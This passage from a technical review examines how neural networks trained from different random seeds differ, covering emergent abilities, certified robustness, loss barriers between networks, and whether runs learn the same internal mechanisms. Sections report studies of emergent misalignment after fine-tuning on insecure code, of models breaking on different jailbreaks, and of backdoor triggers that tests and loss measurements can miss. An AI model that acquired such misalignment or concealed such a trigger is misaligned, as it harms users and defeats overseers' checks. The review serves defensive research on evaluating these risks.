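D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical systems. Ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for images from the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for images from the new one. Ten skin-disease classifiers showed extra variation for one skin type, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.03, in an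 analysis the researchers call exploratory).

### Abilities that only some runs acquire

An average over seeds can also hide two groups of runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition problems with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not.

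As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size would therefore probably have seen the ability appear suddenly. The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. One-layer models failed with every seed, which suggests that a model must reach some minimum size before the seed can affect whether it learns an ability.

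Training a large language model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training with 80 different seeds. The training data mixed news text with four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test.

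For the model with half a billion weights, the result depended on the share of exam questions in the mixture. At 5%, most runs scored close to zero because they did not produce valid answers. At 10%, some runs still scored close to zero, while others reached 25%, the score for guessing, or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level at 10%. Much of this split reflects whether a run learned the answer format, so it is weaker evidence about deeper abilities. All 80 runs also shared most of their starting weights.

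If a dangerous ability appeared in only some runs, a few trial runs could easily miss it. When 30% of runs acquire an ability, three runs will all lack it about a third of the time. Trials on smaller models could also be misleading, because the share of runs that acquire the ability changes with model size.

### Certified robustness

For some safety properties, a defender can try to prove mathematically that an individual network has them. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a verification program proves that changing every pixel by at most ε cannot change the label. Le and Cao (2026) trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits and tried to certify each on the same 100 images in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. At ε = 0.007, the program certified an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between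 networks. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points.

The contrast is less extreme than it looks from these two numbers. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the accuracies had to be close. The program also had only five minutes per image, so it may have failed to find a proof for some images even though the network was robust on them. Finally, small differences in robustness change the certified share most at ε = 0.007. The average share falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so a spread of 29 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the change that a typical image can withstand.

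However, some networks were consistently more robust than others. Those with more certified images in the first half of the test also had more in the second half, with a correlation of at least 0.966, whereas accuracy in Jordan's classifiers showed almost no such correlation. The pattern was weaker in a second experiment, on detecting frost in photographs of Mars, where the standard deviation reached 11.8 points and the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, so a developer who picked the most robust of several networks on one set of images could not count on it being the most robust on another.

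### Misaligned behaviour

Recent work has begun to measure how harmful or deceptive behaviour varies between runs, mostly after fine-tuning and with very few seeds. One focus is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. An AI judge scored the models' completions of 240 unfinished sentences on a ten-point scale.

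Two models were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds, and three were with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. A significant result with only one seed doesn't prove that the two runs really differ. The second seed gave the larger gap in all five models. If each seed were equally likely to give the larger gap, the same seed would do so in all five about once in 16 times by chance, but the pattern might also reflect something that runs with the same seed number shared, such as the order of the examples.

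The seed may also affect when misalignment appears. In two fine-tuning runs of the 235-billion-weight version of Qwen3, each about 40 steps long, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came after 24 steps with one seed and after 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein, who report these results, recommend stopping fine-tuning early. Because the right stopping point may depend on the seed, developers should probably check each run separately instead of reusing a stopping point.

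Other evidence suggests that a narrow training run is unlikely to avoid misalignment by chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find one that produced less general misalignment. None gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss. In most experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They varied the schedule rather than the seed, so this is indirect evidence about the trained distribution.

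Runs can change a model in the same direction but by different amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of several models with five seeds, and every resulting model was more harmful than the original. The harmfulness score varied most for a Llama model with about a billion weights, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

With other measurements, even the sign of the result can change with the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models for either accuracy or faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each aim, and measured how strongly behaviour depended on the reasoning. The three runs trained for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the three trained for faithfulness scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each score was statistically significant within its own run, so anyone with only the second accuracy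 run would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained in the same way differ in which prompts defeat their safety training. An attack that works on one run may therefore fail on another.

### What a few runs can establish

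Testing one network more thoroughly does not reduce the uncertainty about other seeds. Suppose that a defender trains R networks and tests each on N random prompts. The variance of the average score is

s²/R + t²/(RN)

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is the standard deviation between prompts within a run. With one run, a million prompts would make the second term negligible and leave the first unchanged. The problem affects even large studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data with one seed for each, and its authors acknowledge that their error estimates do not capture variation between runs.

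A defender usually cares more about rare failures than about the average. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
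| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a set-up that fails a quarter of the time. When n runs all succeed and n is large, the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

These figures assume that the defender recognises every failure. If a test detects only one in ten of the networks that have a hidden trigger, 50 clean results put the upper limit on the share of such networks at 58%, not 5.8%. Improving the test can therefore help more than adding runs.

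The failure rate is also uncertain when a few runs do fail. Two outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%, assuming the rate is the same at every size. Both outliers were among the ten runs at the largest size, and the interval for that size alone is 2.5% to 56%. Neither interval is much use for estimating the rate in a model a thousand times larger, which has a different trained distribution.

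A frontier model is usually trained only once. The largest repeated language-model runs that van der Wal and colleagues list are ten models with 7 billion weights each, whose checkpoints are not public. A defender can still test a single network directly, and for failures that show up in tests, this is better evidence than the behaviour of networks trained from other seeds. For failures that tests miss, one apparently clean run puts almost no limit on the failure rate across seeds.

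Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so a developer could repeat it with many seeds. In the BERT family, those repeats may capture most of the variation between seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a comparison in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on task answers than changing the fine-tuning seed. But the bound would apply only to networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If pretraining had given that model a hidden trigger that fine-tuning did not remove, all the fine-tuned copies would share the trigger.

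## Straight paths of low loss between trained networks

If every run of a training set-up ended in the same low-loss region of weight space, a defender could treat the runs as variations on one solution. Separate regions might mean that the runs had learned different strategies, as some of McCoy and colleagues' BERT classifiers did. Researchers test whether two networks share a region by averaging their weights and measuring the loss of the averaged network.

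### The loss barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights from two runs. The points on the straight line between them are the weighted averages (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − (1 − λ)L(θ₁) − λL(θ₂) ]

Two networks have linear mode connectivity, or are linearly connected, if this barrier is near zero.

A barrier can appear between two networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute

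f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which equals x for every input. Its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are also (1, −1). Swapping the neurons changes both pairs to (−1, 1) and leaves the function unchanged, because neuron order is a symmetry. But the average of the two settings has every weight equal to zero, so the network at the midpoint outputs zero everywhere. At a general point on the line, the network outputs (1 − 2λ)²x. If the training inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is zero at both ends and ½ in the middle, which gives a barrier of ½. Undoing the swap makes the two sets of weights identical and removes the barrier.

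### Curved paths

Curved paths of low loss are much easier to find than straight ones. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) found curves of nearly constant loss between networks trained from different starting weights, although the straight lines between the same networks crossed barriers. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton et al., 2021) extended such curves to multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many runs.

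One simple kind of curve is

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where the researcher trains a third set of weights, θ₁₂, to keep the loss low along the way. The curve is therefore partly a product of the data used to find it.

Spare neurons explain why such paths are so common. Suppose the network above has two more hidden neurons with outgoing weights of zero. Their incoming weights can change without affecting the output, so they can become copies of the first two. The outgoing weights can then move gradually from the originals to the copies, which frees the originals to exchange their incoming weights. Once the outgoing weights move back, the two original neurons have swapped places, and the network's output has stayed the same throughout. With enough spare neurons, the outgoing weights can move in the same way from one network to a completely different one. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*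 (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) states more generally that in a sufficiently large network, a continuous low-loss path joins any two solutions, even if they rely on entirely different features of the input. A curved low-loss path between two runs is therefore little evidence that they are alike.

### How early two copies separate

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when in training the region a network ends up in is settled. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then measured how much the error rate rose along the straight line between the two copies' final weights, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

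When the copies shared only their starting weights, only a small digit classifier passed this test. For all the larger networks, the error along the path between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The copies stayed connected if they separated after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the figures were 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. These percentages are for test error. For error on the training images, the ResNet-50 copies had to separate later to stay connected, and the Inception-v3 copies still had a barrier between them at the latest separation point tested.

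Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the separation, and the barriers were the same. So for these networks, the shorter time that late copies usually have to drift apart does not explain the result. The finding also agrees with the early sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues reported.

### Reordering the neurons

Runs from different seeds start from different weights, so barriers between them are expected. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that these barriers come only from the order of the neurons. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, some reordering will remove the barrier between almost any two solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds.

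Their main evidence was indirect. Barriers between separate runs looked statistically like barriers between random reorderings of a single network. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this could also happen if the runs fell into several groups that no reordering could join. In *Git Re-Basin*, they looked for the reorderings directly.

Their fastest method, weight matching, searches for the reordering π that minimises the distance ‖θ₁ − π(θ₂)‖. Finding the best reordering is computationally intractable in general for networks with more than one hidden layer, so the algorithm improves the reordering of one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no layer's reordering can be improved. This takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

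Weight matching removed the barrier entirely between digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. It did the same for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were 32 times their normal width. At normal width a barrier remained. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the barrier fell by 67%, but the averaged network classified only 51% of images correctly, compared with about 76% for a typical ResNet-50. Ainsworth and colleagues list further failures:

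- networks in the early stages of training,
- VGG networks trained on handwritten digits,
- simple digit classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent with too low a learning rate, or by Adam with too high a one, and
- ConvNeXt, an architecture with unusually few reordering symmetries.

None of these failures refutes the conjecture, because the algorithm may have missed a suitable reordering. ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ orderings, far too many to check.

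Ainsworth and colleagues also built a pair of networks by hand that no reordering of neurons can connect by a straight path of low loss. The task is to label a point in a square positive if x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. The two give exactly the same output everywhere in the square, yet all four possible reorderings leave a barrier. With no reordering, for instance, the network at the midpoint gives the same output for every input. So if trained networks are usually connected after reordering, the reason is the kind of weights training tends to produce, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

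A single shared region would require more than a suitable reordering for each pair. Aligning networks B and C with A doesn't guarantee that B and C are connected to each other. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) therefore separates weaker and stronger forms of the claim, and notes that the conjecture's supporters had not formally stated the strong form. Some evidence supports the strong form in easy cases. Ainsworth and colleagues aligned and averaged five digit classifiers at once, and the averaged network scored 98.3% on test images, against 98.5–98.7% for the originals. Their algorithm repeatedly aligns each network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may have a high loss, and merges networks in pairs instead.

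### Repairs and proofs

Some of the remaining barrier arises because averaging imperfectly matched neurons reduces the variance of their activations. If two matched neurons each have activations with variance 1 across the training images, and the correlation between them is r, their average has variance (1 + r)/2, which is 0.75 when r is 0.5. Over many layers, the signal can fade almost completely. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues call this variance collapse in *REPAIR* (2022), and correct it by rescaling the inputs to each neuron's activation function in the averaged network. This reduced the barrier from 16% to 1.5% for a ResNet-18 of ordinary width on CIFAR-10, and by 74% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

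Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line. Their result supports the idea that separate runs learn neurons that mostly correspond, but strictly speaking it does not establish linear connectivity.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent are, with high probability, linearly connected after reordering neurons. For deeper networks it derives bounds on the necessary width, but assumes that the weights of different neurons are independent. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu find that when two-layer ReLU networks learn to imitate another network, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again as the width increases.

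*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows how reordering hidden neurons can connect separate regions of solutions in linear networks. When the weight matrices are square and invertible, the zero-loss solutions of a two-layer network form two disconnected pieces. The first matrix has a positive determinant in one piece and a negative determinant in the other, so any continuous path between them must pass through a determinant of zero, where the matrix is not invertible. Swapping two hidden neurons flips the sign of the determinant and so moves a solution from one piece to the other. With such swaps allowed, the paper's theorem gives a path between any two solutions, though not necessarily a straight one.

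### Connection without alignment

Low barriers between very wide networks may not depend on matching neurons. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged such networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width, the averaged network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 percentage points below that of the originals, compared with 5.1 points below with weight matching. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also did little harm.

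Ito and colleagues explain this by the low rank of the trained weight matrices, meaning that each matrix responds to only a few directions in its input. In a very wide layer, the directions that two networks use are likely to be almost perpendicular. The weights of the first network then barely react to the signals of the second, and the averaged network carries both computations side by side. Each layer halves both signals, so after ℓ layers the output is

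f_ℓ(average) ≈ (½)^ℓ [ f_ℓ(θ₁) + f_ℓ(θ₂) ]

The averaged network therefore acts like an ensemble of two networks whose outputs are added together. Its outputs are small, which makes its predictions too uncertain and raises the loss. Multiplying the outputs by one constant corrects this without changing any predicted label. Ito and colleagues find that the barrier is near zero only after this correction. When they raised the rank of the matrices by weakening the weight decay, the effect disappeared.

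An ensemble can be accurate even when its members work in quite different ways, so a low barrier between very wide networks is weaker evidence of a shared solution than it first appears.

### Transformers

Transformers have symmetries beyond reordering. Their layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer normalises before using. A common form of normalisation divides the list by its overall size, which rotation does not change. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the neighbouring weight matrices to compensate therefore leaves the model's function unchanged.

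Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, combined one such rotation with reorderings of neurons and attention heads. They began with a version of weight matching, then used gradient descent to adjust the alignment so that averages of the two networks had low loss. They tested this on small image classifiers and on two language models with GPT-2's design but only six layers. The table gives the loss barriers.

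| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned rotation removed the barrier for the image classifiers but left a barrier of 0.41 between the language models. At the worst point on the line, the network typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than the original models do. This barrier is much smaller than without alignment but still noticeable, and the result comes from a single pair of models far smaller than those in current use.

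*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) similarly summarises the field as finding that straight paths of low loss typically do not connect the raw weights of trained networks, but often do once researchers account for symmetries. Most of this evidence comes from models trained from scratch and tested on ordinary data.

### Groups of runs with different strategies

Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that runs starting from the same pretrained weights all end in one region. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a clear exception in fine-tuned text classifiers. They took the 100 BERT inference classifiers of McCoy and colleagues, and fine-tuned another 100 copies of BERT to recognise duplicate questions and 48 to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Every run started from the same pretrained weights.

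Juneja and colleagues first compared the five inference classifiers that relied least on word overlap with the five that relied on it most. Straight paths between networks in the same set had low loss, but on paths between the two sets, the loss on ordinary examples rose to a clear barrier.

To divide all the networks into groups, they defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line joining two networks. Unlike the ordinary barrier, it also detects bumps in the loss that lie below the straight line between the endpoint losses. They computed it for every pair of networks, using only ordinary validation examples, and gave the results to a standard clustering algorithm. The table gives each group's average scores on ordinary data and on tests designed to expose shortcuts or present unfamiliar grammar.

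| Task and measure | Group | Ordinary test | Diagnostic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | 88 runs | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| | 12 runs | 83.9% | 9.6% |
| Duplicate questions (F1) | Larger | 0.879 | 0.436 |
| | Smaller | 0.872 | 0.424 |
| Grammar (correlation) | 47 runs | 0.601 | 0.537 |
| | 1 run | 0.600 | 0.576 |

In the inference task, the networks in the smaller group behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group used sentence structure, but they tended to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause within it. This shortcut fails for "If it rains, the match will stop", which does not imply "it rains". Neither group had learned the task properly, and the larger group's 30.1% on the word-overlap test is worse than guessing.

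The groups also seem stable. Juneja and colleagues followed the duplicate-question classifiers during fine-tuning and found that networks near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, while those well inside either group moved further in. More training would therefore not have moved most of the runs in the smaller group into the larger one. When they applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and colleagues within each attention head, the best match was the existing neuron order, so differences in neuron order probably do not explain the barriers.

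There are several reasons for caution. The groups also differed in their ordinary scores, and for duplicate questions the ordinary score tracked the grouping better than the diagnostic one did. The barriers may not be what matters, since plain distance between the weights predicted behaviour about as well as the convexity gap. The grammar result depends on a single unusual run. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups, and it did much better on the word-overlap test. With BERT itself, training the new output layer before the rest of the network greatly reduced the barriers. Separate groups therefore depend on the training set-up, so a defender can't assume they exist or rule them out.

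Where they do exist, a defender can use them. The convexity gap on the training data alone also predicted which strategy a network used, so a defender could compare weights on familiar examples to show that a new run belongs to an unusual group. The defender would still need a diagnostic test to find out what that group does wrong.

### Barriers and mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two trained networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes to their inputs. A network is invariant to a change, such as a new background behind an object, if the change does not raise its loss on average.

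They tested this by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained with the box learned to rely on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. Curved low-loss paths joined the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after the neurons were reordered. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned box-reliant networks on images without boxes. With a low learning rate, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and continued to rely on the box. With a high learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between them and the network stopped relying on the box.

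Lubana and colleagues also used a barrier to change a network's mechanism. In one setting, 60% of the original training images contained the box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network scored 98.4% when the box was in the right place and 23.6% when its position was random. They then added one term to the loss that forced a barrier between the new weights and the old, and another that encouraged similar internal activations with and without the box. The scores became 71.5% and 73.4%, so the network had largely stopped using the box. Both terms were necessary for this change.

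Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand two networks that give identical outputs, and so share every invariance, but no reordering of neurons connects them by a straight path of low loss. The conjecture can therefore hold only for networks that training finds, or with a broader notion of symmetry. In practice, a barrier may also mean that the alignment method failed or that the networks are too narrow.

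### Inputs that the loss leaves out

A low barrier does not imply similar behaviour, although a defender would mostly like to make that inference. Lubana and colleagues do not claim that it does, and a linear model provides a counterexample. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both equal the correct answer in every training example. The weights (1, 0) use only the first feature and (0, 1) only the second. Both fit the data perfectly, as does every point on the line between them, so the barrier is zero. But on the input (1, −1), the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

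Flat loss along a path shows only that the average loss on a particular set of examples stays low. Inputs outside that set don't affect the average, and rare inputs inside it have very little effect. If a trigger appears in one in a million examples and raises the loss on them by 10, the average rises by 0.00001, far too little to appear as a barrier. Two networks could therefore have no detectable barrier between them even if only one had a backdoor.

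Juneja and colleagues observed the problem in real classifiers when they found a curved path between a network that relied on word overlap and one that relied on it less. Along the curve, the loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant, but the loss on the word-overlap test had peaks between the two networks. On straight lines between two networks that both relied on word overlap, the loss on that test fell well below its value at either end. So behaviour on unusual inputs can vary a great deal within a region where the loss on ordinary inputs barely changes.

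One remedy is to measure the barrier on the unusual inputs as well. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected along a path if the loss stays low on the original data and on every altered version, such as one with the box removed or moved. They could run this test because they had added the box themselves, whereas a defender looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know which alterations to try.

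## Whether separate runs learn the same internal mechanism

Loss barriers give only indirect evidence about how networks work. Examining the internal computations of several trained networks and comparing them is more direct. The best-understood examples are tiny networks that do arithmetic, and even for these, researchers disagree about whether separate runs learn the same mechanism.

### Kinds of sameness

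A network's mechanism is the series of intermediate computations that leads from its input to its output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four ways in which two networks can be alike:

- functional: they give the same outputs for the same inputs,
- algorithmic: they reach those outputs by the same steps,
- representational: their internal activations contain the same information, and
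- implementation: individual parts, such as neurons, do the same specialised jobs.

Two networks that sort lists perfectly are functionally the same, but they may use different sorting algorithms.

Representational similarity is the easiest internal property to measure, because it requires no understanding of either network. A popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, stores their activations in matrices X and Y with one row per input, subtracts each column's average, and computes

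CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if Y is a rotated copy of X, and 0 if no column of X is correlated with any column of Y. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, question whether such measures capture what researchers want to know, since networks may learn similar features in different ways.

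### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to compute a + b modulo 59. Many of these networks place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, representing a by the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes.

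Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found a mechanism that Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c. This gives c the score

cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

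With a single frequency, the correct sum scores 1 but the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so networks add the scores from several frequencies. With the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

The pizza mechanism averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. By another trigonometric identity, the average is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

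This point lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can double the angle approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The score for c becomes

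|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums differ. Using other frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

CKA can mislead in both directions. Two clock networks, one with frequency 3 and one with frequency 17, use the same algorithm, yet the CKA between their ideal circles is exactly 0. A clock and a pizza that both use frequency 3 start from identical circles, so the CKA at that stage is 1, but they combine the numbers differently.

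### What decides between clock and pizza

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the mechanisms. The first compared how the scores respond to a small change in each input's point. The two responses are the same in a pizza but generally differ in a clock, and their similarity was 99% in the typical pizza network and 33% in the typical clock. The second measured how much the correct answer's score depends on a − b. It depended strongly on a − b in the pizza, as the formula predicts, but much less in the clock.

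The typical clock network had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position draws on the others. The pizza network had attention fixed to be uniform. The researchers then trained many networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention. More ordinary attention favoured the clock, because attention can do the multiplication the clock needs, while wider layers favoured the pizza. Some networks seemed to use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Attention and width belong to the training set-up, so the choice between clock and pizza depends mostly on the trained distribution rather than the seed.

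Many runs learned neither mechanism in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly met a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The mixed attention settings and the strict test may explain part of the discrepancy, but the low share is a reason not to generalise from the networks that researchers choose to explain.

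### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out the same algorithm. The paper compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one. Because the modulus, 59, is prime, it can't be split into smaller moduli, so the sets of candidates are only approximate.

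The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59, and seven for n = 590. In experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n. But a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

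A follow-up goes further and disputes that the clock occurs in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, model the input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the neurons together receive the sum of the two points, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons receive both points separately, and the pairs of points form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Neither case gives the products of coordinates that the clock algorithm uses.

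To see which case occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. A neuron's activation peaks at a = b when φ and ψ are equal. Neurons peaked at or near a = b in networks with ordinary attention, in those with uniform attention, and in those that add the two embeddings. The distributions of these peaks were almost the same for the two attention designs. The fourth design, which receives the two embeddings side by side, learned the torus. The researchers also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and found the pizza's flat disc in its first layer.

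Zhong and colleagues measured how the scores respond to changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the values entering the hidden neurons. A single abstract algorithm can also leave out details that a defender needs, such as which inputs are most likely to cause errors. In disc networks, a group of neurons with one frequency responds weakly when a and b are opposite on its circle, while the same kind of group in a torus network responds about equally to all pairs.

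### A family of solutions

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations. Given two reorderings of five objects, the network must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 such reorderings, so the task has 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians can represent each reordering g by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that combining reorderings corresponds to multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks multiply such matrices and score each answer c by

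trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest at the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock's.

Six basic choices of ρ are useful for this task, and a network can use any combination of them. Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned the "sign" representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Most runs used two representations, but some used more, and a few of the six appeared less often or never. Runs also learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, in which runs follow the same principles, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same features and circuits. They conclude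 that interpreting one network is not enough to understand the others.

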